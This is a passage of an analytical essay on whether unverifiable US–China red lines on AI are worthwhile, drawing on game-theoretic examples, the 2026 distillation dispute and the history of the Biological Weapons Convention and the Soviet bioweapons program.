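The most common warning is about false assurance, which means believing a rival is more restrained than the evidence warrants because it signed an agreement. An invented example shows how little a signature on an uncheckable ban should reassure anyone. A government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is running a forbidden program. Honest states sign the ban with probability 0.9, because a few stay out for unrelated reasons. Cheating states sign with probability 0.8, because signing costs them little. Once the rival has signed, the chance that it is cheating is

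(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.28.

The signature has lowered the estimate by only about two percentage points. If inspectors were likely to catch cheaters, fewer cheaters would sign. With a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.8, the result is

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.09.

An uncheckable ban does harm when leaders treat a signature on it as if it had lowered the estimate to 9%. Suppose that defenses such as vaccines and disease surveillance cost 15, and that facing a cheating rival without them would cause a loss of 100. At the correct estimate of 28%, going without defenses means an expected loss of 28, so they are worth buying. A leader who believes the figure is 9% expects to lose only 9 and cuts the program. That saves 15 but adds a true expected loss of 28, leaving the country 13 worse off. Without the ban, the leader would have kept the 30% estimate and the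 defenses.

On these figures, a government learns more from a refusal than from a signature. If a state refuses to sign, the chance that it is cheating rises from 30% to about 46%. This is a modest argument for offering the pledge, but only 13% of states would refuse it, and slightly more than half of those would be honest.

Supporters can reply that intelligence services need not relax after a rival signs, since they can keep the same informants and intercept the same messages as before. The American government has shown no sign of relaxing so far. The Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Bessent announced the understanding on human control of military decisions the day after the meeting and also said that American laboratories had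 to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were already being used in cyberattacks.

A few days of continued suspicion are weak evidence about what would happen over twenty years. And the people who collect intelligence don't set the budget. A president who has presented an agreement as a personal success has a motive to doubt reports that it is failing, and a legislature looking for savings has a motive to believe him. The reply therefore works best for a government that decides on its defenses before it signs and protects their funding afterwards.

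### When the ban holds back only one side

A government can estimate its rival's conduct correctly and still end up worse off if it keeps the ban and its rival doesn't. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, published the week before a Trump–Xi summit, describes two ways this one-sided restraint can happen. A state may leave an agreement openly, as Japan left the naval treaties of the interwar period, or stay in and cheat, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention. The institute, an American think tank that favors free markets, advises the United States to talk to China but sign nothing.

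Japan's withdrawal has little to do with verification, because Japan announced it. Congress's reluctance to pay for warships also held the US navy back, since the United States had not built all the ships that the treaties allowed. The Soviet case is much closer to an AI red line.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect a treaty to restrain mainly the United States, because American courts and officials would enforce it at home while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody enforced it in China. They write that Beijing favors AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". They infer this intention from China's conduct under trade agreements and from German and Soviet precedents, which are not direct evidence of a plan.

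The legal asymmetry would matter even if Beijing had no such plan. In the earlier example, a violation was worth 10 and a violator who was exposed lost 120. If journalists, courts and whistleblowers give an open state a 30% chance of exposure, it expects to lose 36 and complies. A closed state with a 5% chance expects to lose 6 and violates the ban. The domestic template argument then becomes an objection, because the more effectively Congress writes a red line into law, the more it restricts American developers, whatever happens in China.

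Dodge and Hochberg add a less familiar objection, that arms control limited what Americans could learn about the restricted weapons while a cheating rival kept learning. Similarly, if a broad AI ban stopped government scientists from testing how much a model helps with pathogens, they would understand less about what a rival's model could do. An exemption for defensive testing would avoid this, but a cheating state could use the same exemption to disguise its violations.

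Their example of German rearmament after the First World War supports a different conclusion from the one critics of unverifiable bans usually draw. As they tell it, other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to enforce it. On that account, those governments would have learned nothing new from better inspection.

Many American objections are about the speed of AI development. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that China could ignore an unverifiable agreement on pace, so the agreement would in practice slow only the United States. After the September summit, Trump also rejected a slowdown. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. An American company that accepted a speed limit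 its Chinese competitors ignored could lose its lead.

A narrow behavioral red line need not have this drawback. If governments pledge only to avoid conduct they already reject, the pledge gives a cheating rival no added advantage. The United States gave up biological weapons long ago, so it would lose nothing it plans to use by promising not to build AI systems that design them. Lewis's own view of biological weapons supports this reply. He considers them easy to make but hard to use, since they may infect the attacker, and he doesn't think AI changes that.

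The five red lines that scientists proposed in Beijing differ by this standard. No government wants a model that deceives its own developers. A ban on systems able to carry out serious cyberattacks would require the United States and China to give up something they value, because both break into foreign computers. How much companies would give up under the line on self-improvement depends on what counts as human approval. If a manager's signature on each training run is enough, they give up little, but if a person has to understand every change, they may have to work much more slowly.

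A state that promises to keep avoiding something does not change its conduct, so the benefit has to come from other states, or from later leaders who would otherwise have been tempted. Supporters who answer the charge of one-sided restraint by saying that the United States already avoids the banned conduct should not also claim that the ban would have large immediate effects on the United States.

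### Chinese suspicions

Chinese critics suspect that American talk of restraint is a competitive move. Amodei called for a slower pace of development in September, and the following Monday a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused American AI executives of spreading "threat narratives" and provoking confrontation. The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, relaying a Washington Post report, also reports that a Global Times column called the proposal an attempt at a quiet cold war in AI. China's minister of state security wrote in an official journal that some countries invoke national security to keep others away from advanced technology.

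Experts on arms control describe a similar attitude among Chinese strategists. *MAD problem* cites Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment as saying that these strategists are generally skeptical of agreements with a technologically superior rival. Some people in China also fear that a request to share safety data is a ruse to obtain technical secrets. According to people familiar with the 2024 talks in Geneva, Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety there until the United States lifted its export controls on advanced chips.

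These critics worry about what an agreement would do even if everyone kept it. If two states slow down equally, the leader stays ahead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal on pace that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. Lewis, by contrast, suspects that Beijing might negotiate on AI just to slow the United States. He recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Inspectors would not remove suspicions about who benefits from the terms. A ban on helping people make biological weapons should arouse fewer such suspicions than a limit on the pace of AI development, because it leaves each country's position in the race roughly unchanged.

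Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, adds the condition that each side needs enough confidence that the other is also constrained. She thinks a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. How much confidence is enough depends on what a government loses if its rival cheats. A 28% chance of cheating might be far too high for a limit on pace, but it might hardly matter for a ban on conduct that the government doesn't want anyway.

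### Effort that could go to checkable rules

Summits are short, and leaders who sign a pledge may feel they have dealt with the problem. Lewis suspects that blanket bans appeal to commentators and Congress because they don't require the hard work of identifying specific risks. He would rather amend existing non-proliferation agreements. Dodge and Hochberg's article calls multilateral AI governance frameworks "a diversion at best" and proposes strict export controls on chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access instead. Dodge and Hochberg say that the AI model Claude wrote most of the part containing that passage, using ideas that one of them had developed in conversation with it.

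Amodei ranks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, as the most feasible agreement with China, ahead of pre-release testing or a speed limit (AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*). A critic could argue that such a ban is feasible because it is hard to check, and that governments may take this easy step and do nothing more.

The White House accord of September shows how this might look within one country. In it, the leaders of six companies said they "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States writes that a government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a commitment. By law,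 his committee's agreements with companies had to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the psychologist Gary Marcus reads the accord as the companies' decision not to accept regulation. He also points out that it omits any slowdown in development, which some of the same executives had asked for about two weeks earlier.

A stronger rule may never have been available for the accord to replace, since Trump had rejected a slowdown two weeks before he signed it. To show that a pledge diverts effort, critics need a case in which governments could have adopted a checkable rule but dropped it after signing something vaguer. Neither Lewis nor Dodge and Hochberg offer such a case for AI.

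People also get around the checkable rules. Dodge and Hochberg note that Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly misrepresenting where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going. They also cite a Reuters review of public tenders that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Chip controls may well be worth the effort, but they don't make a government much more certain about how a rival's models behave. A few diplomats can draft a pledge while engineers work on better ways to track chips, so governments can do both as long as their leaders stay interested.

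### Why an accusation is so hard to settle

A government that thinks another has crossed a red line has to decide how much of its evidence to reveal. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to reveal intelligence about violations but hold back for fear of exposing their sources and methods. If an informant in a foreign ministry has described a secret bioweapons model, publishing the details could get her arrested. If the accuser withholds them, other governments have to take the accusation on trust, which its rivals have no reason to do.

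The accused government has trouble too, because it cannot prove that it has no secret program. It could open one data center to inspectors, but the accuser could always say that the model was in another. The government looks guilty if it refuses an inspection, but allowing one may give away military and commercial secrets without ending the suspicion.

Dual-use technology makes honest mistakes more likely. Lewis recalls that in 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and nearby soil samples seemed to connect it with weapons production. Sudan denied the charge and asked the UN to investigate, which the United States opposed. A government judging an AI system from outside would often have even less evidence.

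Vague wording, like that in Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI, lets both sides claim they complied. The two governments could agree on every fact and still accuse each other of bad faith.

A public accusation can also affect whether other countries comply. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicizing violations can weaken a rule, because it raises the known rate of noncompliance and makes violations look more threatening. The government in the earlier example stopped complying with the ban once it put the chance that its rival was cheating above 40%, and a well-documented accusation could push several governments past that point. Carnegie and Carson find that enforcers who understand this danger publicize violations selectively. So a government that knows of a violation may stay silent to protect the rule, while one that cares little for the rule can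 make accusations freely.

An international organization can help with the secrecy. Carnegie and Carson collected data on intelligence disclosures and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that once the International Atomic Energy Agency became better at protecting secret intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The drawback, they argue, is that the states supplying the intelligence gain some quiet leverage. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also considers such sharing critical to verifying arms control, but risky for both the intelligence agencies and the verification organization. Iraq illustrates the risk to the organization. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections there to eavesdrop on the government.

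No comparable body exists for AI. A new one would have to keep secrets from its own members and employ people who could tell a dangerous model from an ordinary one. It would also need something to inspect. A nuclear inspector with a tip about a hidden facility can ask to visit it, but an inspector with a tip about a model may arrive after someone has moved the files.

### The distillation dispute of 2026

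The United States and China spent much of 2026 accusing each other over distillation, which means training a model to imitate the outputs of a more capable one. Developers often distill their own models, but this dispute was about copying a competitor's model without permission. In February, OpenAI warned American lawmakers that the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to copy its models, and Anthropic said it had identified "industrial-scale" campaigns by DeepSeek and two other laboratories.

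The White House made the same charge in April. Its science director, Michael Kratsios, wrote that entities based mainly in China were using tens of thousands of surrogate accounts to avoid detection, and that distillation let them strip security protocols from the resulting models (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*). If he is right, the dispute has some bearing on red lines as well as on intellectual property, because a copy without safeguards could help people whom the original would refuse. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations "pure slander" (The American Conservative, *U.S. Accuses China of ‘Industrial-Scale’ AI theft*).

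In July Beijing made a similar charge, that American companies had trained their models on Chinese examples (AFP, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026). On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The advisory was more detailed than earlier American accusations, and in it the agencies said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The claim about government awareness matters most between governments and is probably the hardest to prove in public, because evidence of what officials knew tends to come from informants or intercepted messages.

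China's response the next day shows why more detail would not have been enough. The Foreign Ministry called the accusations unfounded and said that China had developed its AI through its own strength. The Commerce Ministry disputed that distillation was wrong. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies. Complete account records could show who had copied what, but not whether copying a competitor's model this way broke a rule that China accepted.

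Neither government has shown any public sign of changing its position. The companies hold much of the technical evidence, and publishing how they link surrogate accounts to one another would help the next group avoid detection. The unresolved accusations did not stop Trump and Xi from meeting two weeks after the advisory and agreeing on an AI dialogue and an incident channel.

### Whether a ban makes accusations worse

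Supporters of unverifiable bans can point out that the distillation dispute arose without any treaty on the subject. Rivals accuse each other even without a ban, so a red line would not be to blame for every accusation made after it was signed. A ban could even reduce disputes about what counts as misconduct if governments drafted it more clearly than the September accord.

A ban between states can still make violations more serious. A company that breaks another company's terms of use risks sanctions or a lawsuit, but a state that breaks a security agreement gives its rival a reason to abandon the agreement. In a recent parallel, Trump accused China of secretly conducting a nuclear test in 2020 and threatened to resume American testing, according to The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026). China denied the charge. Such disputes can arise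 over small tests even though an international network of seismic stations monitors for nuclear explosions, and there would be no instruments to detect a hidden AI model.

War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) suggests judging the current US–China arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and accidental escalation. The arrangements have no verification or enforcement, and they restrain neither country's AI development. The incident channel might help with accusations, because a government could raise a suspicion privately before either side had taken a public position. That would avoid advertising violations to other countries, but it would not protect the accuser's sources, because the accused government is the one that would look for them.

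Some accusations about AI can be settled without spying or inspections. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation that found the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 less reliable than American models at refusing requests to make biological weapons. Anyone can download the model from its developer, Moonshot AI, so Chinese scientists can repeat the test and publish their own results. If a red line set a minimum refusal rate on a standard list of requests, both governments could check whether the model met that rate.

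## What happened under the Biological Weapons Convention

Supporters and critics of unverifiable red lines both cite the Biological Weapons Convention. Supporters point out that no government openly claims to have biological weapons. Critics reply that after signing the treaty, the Soviet Union expanded its secret program into the largest ever known. Both facts are correct, but the two sides disagree about how much the treaty affected what governments did. Judging that requires knowing what the two superpowers wanted before they signed and what happened when one government suspected another of cheating.

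### A treaty without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defense. A six-month review by the National Security Council had found that the weapons gave the country no compelling military advantage. In February 1970 Nixon extended the decision to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. He made both decisions without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return.

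British diplomats conceded in a 1968 working paper that verification in the usual sense was impossible, because medicine needs the same organisms and a small laboratory can grow them quickly. But the draft treaty Britain proposed in July 1969 did let the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints that someone had *used* biological weapons.

In *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention*, a short history of the negotiations, Suresh (2025) writes that non-aligned states asked for strict verification. The Soviets feared that inspectors would be spies, while the Americans feared that inspectors would miss a hidden Soviet program. In August 1971 the two superpowers agreed on a text that dropped even the British provision for investigating the use of biological weapons. Members could only consult one another under Article V or complain under Article VI to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet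 Union and the United States each had a veto. States began signing the treaty in April 1972, and it entered into force in March 1975.

The American government signed for reasons other than trust in Moscow. American analysts in the 1960s believed the Soviet Union knew how to make biological weapons, but they had little firm evidence of whether it was doing so, according to declassified intelligence estimates. Around the time of the signing, Nixon privately told Henry Kissinger that the treaty didn't mean anything. When Fred Iklé, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked the Senate to approve the treaty in December 1974, he admitted that compliance would be hard to verify. He considered this tolerable because the weapons had doubtful military value and the United States had already given them up.

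The US government assumed that any government would gain little by cheating, and that a low chance of detection therefore hardly mattered. It was right about its own interests, but Soviet leaders thought they could gain more than it assumed.

### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union was already violating the treaty's main provisions when it signed. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) traces the program to 1928 and dates the decision to rebuild it around genetic engineering to between 1969 and 1971, while diplomats were still negotiating the ban. Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg had earlier written a long history of the program, based largely on interviews with former employees of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organization that did much of the work. Their evidence is weakest on the decision to rebuild the program, because the documents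 are still secret and none of the people they interviewed had the clearance to know what the leaders discussed. Zilinskas therefore has to infer the leaders' motives, and he often says so.

According to Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist, the Soviet program was so unproductive in the late 1960s that the military command considered ending it. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Soviet biology was also weak, because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose false theories displaced genetics for a generation.

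Zilinskas and Leitenberg give most of the credit for reviving the program to Yefim Smirnov, the general and physician who ran it, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers. Ovchinnikov knew how far Soviet biology had fallen behind and apparently concluded that the leadership would pay to catch up only if it expected weapons. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would support ten new drugs, but that one weapon would get full support. Several former colleagues said he had little interest in weapons and wanted the money and influence.

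For the scientists who lobbied for the Soviet program, the benefits included modern laboratories and a way to rebuild their field, so the decision involved more than a government weighing a weapon's value against the risk of exposure. An American official who considered only the military value of biological weapons would have underestimated how much some people in Moscow stood to gain from them.

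The new program grew very large. Zilinskas lists nine disease agents that the Soviets had weaponized before the expansion and fifteen afterwards, including smallpox, plague and the Marburg virus. Four of the fifteen were livestock diseases. The usual estimate is that about 60,000 people worked in the program at its height in the 1980s. That figure comes largely from former insiders, above all Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy director, and probably includes many people who did ordinary civilian work.

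The ban did burden the Soviet program in some of the ways its supporters would expect. According to Zilinskas, the program was classified more highly than even the nuclear program because it was about to become illegal. By keeping it secret, Moscow also gave up any deterrence it could have gained by admitting to the weapons. The secrecy may also have kept them out of ordinary war planning. Two volumes of interviews that American researchers conducted with high-level Soviet planners and analysts between 1990 and 1993 do not contain the word "biological". But secrecy also had a military attraction, since an enemy that did not know about a weapon could not prepare a defense against it.

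Western governments learned about the Soviet biological weapons program slowly. In 1975 American newspapers reported suspicions about some Soviet plants, and an anthrax outbreak in 1979 strengthened those suspicions. The decisive evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The British and American governments first pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Alibek left for the United States in 1992.

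In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive program in violation of the treaty. Russia gave the UN a declaration that dated the last offensive work to March 1992. That September it promised Britain and the United States access to its facilities, but the defense ministry never opened its biological institutes. After Vladimir Putin came to power at the end of 1999, Russia went back to saying that all the Soviet work had been defensive. In recent years the US State Department has reported that Russia still has an offensive program, which Moscow denies.

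A defector exposed the program 17 years after the convention was signed. If the risk of exposure had been 10% a year, as in an earlier example, the program would have had about a one in six chance of staying secret that long. At 4% a year, it would have had an even chance. One case isn't enough to establish the rate, but 10% looks high for a closed state.

The staff's silence is harder to reconcile with the hope that a ban encourages insiders to report violations. If 60,000 people had each decided independently whether to tell a foreign government, an even chance of complete silence would require each to have had only about a 1 in 87,000 chance of talking over the whole 17 years. Most of them probably did not know what their work was for, but if only a tenth did, the figure would still be about 1 in 9,000. Real insiders do not decide independently, and these ones risked prison or worse. The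 KGB had also told them that the Americans were cheating too.

### What Soviet scientists believed about the Americans

According to one account of the program, some Soviet scientists assumed the United States was cheating because the treaty had no verification. That would be an obvious argument for inspections, but the scholarly evidence supports only part of the account. Zilinskas reports that all the former scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed had to attend KGB briefings, where they were told that the United States was developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. This is good evidence of what the scientists heard but weaker evidence of what they believed, since some of them found the briefings slanted, and interviewees who had built illegal weapons had a motive to say they thought they were defending their country.

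Zilinskas does not say that the scientists drew their conclusion from the lack of verification. Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), comes closer to saying so. He writes that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement, and that he changed his mind only after visiting former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991. In his case, something like an inspection corrected a false belief. But this is his own recollection, published after he had moved to the United States, and the rest of his delegation did not publicly agree with him.

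Visits had not always worked so well. The United States let reporters watch it destroy its weapons, and in August 1972 it showed a Soviet team led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, around laboratories it was converting to cancer research. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officials must have known the American program was over but may not have told their subordinates. Soviet military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals get money for their projects. Smirnov's version was probably that the United States had closed its military laboratories and moved the work to companies and universities, a claim that inspectors would have had trouble disproving.

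Some of the confusion came from the American side. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), the former diplomat and intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff argued that American agencies had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret weapons program. He thought this deception might have encouraged the Soviet expansion. Zilinskas also suspects that Soviet officers misread speculative American articles, such as a 1970 piece on "ethnic weapons" in an army journal. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have signaled official approval.

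The lack of inspections probably made it easier for Soviet officials to mislead their own scientists. It is unlikely to have caused the program, because the leadership decided to expand it before there was a treaty to verify. Those leaders also had better information about the United States than the scientists who carried out the decision.

### Sverdlovsk, yellow rain and the Ukrainian laboratories

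In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, during the treaty's first review conference, the Soviet government said that people had eaten or handled contaminated meat. American intelligence analysts thought that many of the victims had inhaled the spores, but they had no access to the city, the patients or the medical records. The United States never took the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation.

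In 1988 Soviet health officials brought autopsy photographs to the United States and, for a while, convinced many of the scientists who heard them that meat had caused the outbreak. One of the officials was Piotr Burgasov, who, according to Zilinskas, had earlier been a deputy head of the Soviet program for defense against biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade the Nixon administration to give up such weapons, also found the Soviet explanation plausible.

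Meselson later led the team that disproved it. Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, said in May 1992 that the military was to blame, and Meselson's team was able to visit the city that year. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) mapped where the victims had been during the day on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the military plant, and farm animals had died in six villages farther along the same line. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

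The map and the tissue samples showed where the anthrax came from. They did not prove a violation, because the treaty lets members work with pathogens for defense, and Meselson's team calculated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the deaths. Proving a violation also required evidence of how much anthrax the plant made and why, which came from defectors and from Yeltsin's admission. The accusation was true, but the accusers could not prove it for about thirteen years, until the Soviet Union had collapsed.

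The "yellow rain" affair began while the Soviet Union was still denying the leak. In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had evidence of toxin attacks in Southeast Asia. The US government said the Soviet Union was supplying fungal toxins to its allies in Laos and Cambodia, and that Soviet forces were using them in Afghanistan. Hmong refugees from Laos described aircraft releasing a yellow substance, followed by illness and death. An American laboratory reported finding these toxins in a leaf and twig from Cambodia.

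Other scientists soon found problems with the evidence. The yellow spots on leaves and stones were mostly pollen. Meselson, the bee expert Thomas Seeley and others showed that the spots matched the droppings of wild honeybees, which sometimes leave their nests in swarms to defecate. Laboratories in several countries failed to find the toxins in most of the samples they tested. Interviewers had often asked the refugees leading questions. A UN team could not settle the matter because Laos and Cambodia refused to let it in.

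Most scientists who have studied the case reject the charge, but the American government never withdrew it. A few researchers still think that some of the refugees' accounts describe real chemical attacks, but such attacks would not show that the yellow spots were a Soviet toxin. Scientists reached the bee explanation in only a few years because they could collect droppings in Thailand without Soviet permission, while nobody could examine the sites of the alleged attacks as freely.

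The US government accused the Soviet Union over both Sverdlovsk and yellow rain, and the weak yellow rain charge probably damaged the strong Sverdlovsk one. A scientist who had seen the government mistake bee droppings for a weapon had some reason to doubt its account of a Soviet anthrax leak, even though the leak was real.

Russia made the most recent major accusation in 2022, shortly after it invaded Ukraine. It claimed that Pentagon-funded laboratories in Ukraine were part of a military biological program. The United States and Ukraine replied that the laboratories did public health work under a US program created after the Cold War to secure dangerous pathogens in former Soviet states. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine but had neither the mandate nor the means to investigate.

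Russia then used both of the treaty's remedies. At its request, the treaty's members held a formal consultative meeting in Geneva in August and September 2022. Many governments rejected the Russian claims, but the members could not agree on a conclusion. In October Russia became the first state to complain to the Security Council under Article VI, and it asked the Council to set up a commission of inquiry. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten Council members abstained.

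Russia has not produced convincing evidence, and most independent experts reject the charge. But the vote did not establish whether the charge was true. Ten countries abstained, endorsing neither side, and Russia could say that the accused had voted to block an investigation. American officials dismissed the accusation as propaganda. If an inspection body had existed, it could have visited the laboratories and reported what it found. Russia might have rejected a report that cleared the laboratories, but undecided governments could have relied on it instead of on their opinions of Moscow and Washington.

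The treaty's procedures settled none of the three disputes. In 1997, Cuba accused the United States of spraying a crop pest over the island from an airplane, and the formal consultation that followed was also inconclusive. That case might have been easier to settle, because the facts seemed simple and the United States seemed to want to clear its name.

### The protocol of 2001 and the talks since

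After the Soviet revelations, the treaty's members tried to add the verification measures that the negotiators had left out in 1971. Government experts studied 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993, and negotiations on a protocol began in 1995. By the spring of 2001, the Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare certain laboratories and factories, allowed visits to them, created a permanent organization, and let members request an investigation when they suspected a violation.

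The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheaters, who could work at undeclared sites, and that visits would put biodefense secrets and confidential business information at risk. The American drug industry also opposed routine visits. The negotiations never recovered, though most other participants had been willing to continue.

The American objection is fairly convincing when applied to a determined cheater. Under the protocol, a Soviet government could have declared its vaccine plants, cleaned them before each visit and kept its military institutes off the list. UN inspectors in Iraq after 1991 had far more power than the protocol would have given anyone, yet Iraq did not admit to an offensive biological program until 1995.

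The objection is less convincing when one state accuses another. An organization with trained investigators and a right of access would have been useful in the dispute over the Ukrainian laboratories, where the accused said they had nothing to hide. If the Soviet Union had accepted such a protocol and then kept investigators out of Sverdlovsk in 1980, its refusal might also have given governments a better reason to doubt the story about meat. An inspection system can therefore be worth having for disputes even if it seldom finds a secret program.

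For more than twenty years, American governments were reluctant to reopen the subject. Then, on 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the treaty, using an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, called the announcement unexpected. The announcement did not specify what the AI would examine or who would have to provide the data. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that such a system cannot create a verification regime that the members have not agreed to. The system could help members collect, compare and interpret the information they already exchange.

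The administration has provided few details. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on The Trench blog by an observer who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the idea and that no background paper followed. On 15 December 2025, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno presented the initiative at a lunchtime event in Geneva. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag problematic research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification mainly as a distant goal and did not connect it with AI when he discussed it in his last paragraph.

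In 2022 the treaty's members created a working group to strengthen it. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) lists compliance and verification as one of the group's seven topics. According to The Trench, the group failed to finish its report in December 2025. Russia then blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that was supposed to consider the results, so the meeting lasted one day instead of three. Approving the draft report would only have continued the negotiations in another open-ended group, which would have developed concrete measures on compliance and verification, possibly including legally binding ones.

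NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes how governments made some progress in August 2026 on a body that would review new science and technology, but disagreed deeply over controls on exporting biological materials and equipment. They had only five negotiating days left to finish a report for the 2027 review conference. After more than half a century, governments are still discussing which group should design the checks on compliance with the treaty.

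### What would have happened without the treaty

Britain had abandoned its offensive program in the 1950s, and the United States announced the end of its own more than two years before it signed the treaty, so the treaty did not cause either decision. This weakens the case of supporters of unverified norms who point to the end of open programs. The treaty may have made the American decision harder to reverse, and it gave countries that had never had a program a simple way to promise not to start one.

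A comparison with chemical weapons suggests that the American promise did matter later. Nixon halted the production of chemical weapons in 1969, but no treaty prohibited their possession, and in 1987 the United States began making them again in response to the Soviet arsenal. The Reagan administration also believed that the Soviet Union was violating the biological treaty, but expanded only defensive biological research. The ban is one plausible reason for the difference. Another is that generals knew how they would use chemical weapons on a European battlefield and were much less sure about biological ones.

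The same comparison also helps the critics. If the treaty stopped the United States from responding in kind, it restrained the side that complied while the Soviet Union kept violating it. Zilinskas writes that NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for an attack with the diseases the Soviets had developed against livestock and crops, and that the treaty's weaknesses became widely understood only after 1989. This is decent evidence that the treaty gave false assurance, though Nixon's decision and American officials' low opinion of the weapons could by themselves explain much of the lack of preparation.

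As far as anyone knows, the Soviet Union never used biological weapons against the West, so the United States was not harmed in a war by its own restraint, though that was partly luck. The scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed had no access to the war plans, but many of them thought the weapons were meant for China. Zilinskas infers that in a war with the United States, the Soviet Union could in theory have spread contagious diseases among the survivors of a nuclear exchange. An American biological arsenal might have done little to deter a government that was already willing to accept the enormous number of deaths from nuclear weapons.

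The Soviet Union would probably have expanded its program without the treaty, since the leadership had decided to do so before signing. It might even have built a larger one if it could have worked openly. On the other hand, Ovchinnikov and Smirnov needed a frightening account of American intentions to get funding. An open Soviet program might also have provoked an American one, which would have given both sides a better reason to continue. We cannot test any of this, but I doubt the Soviet program would have been smaller without the treaty, and nothing in the record suggests it would have been.

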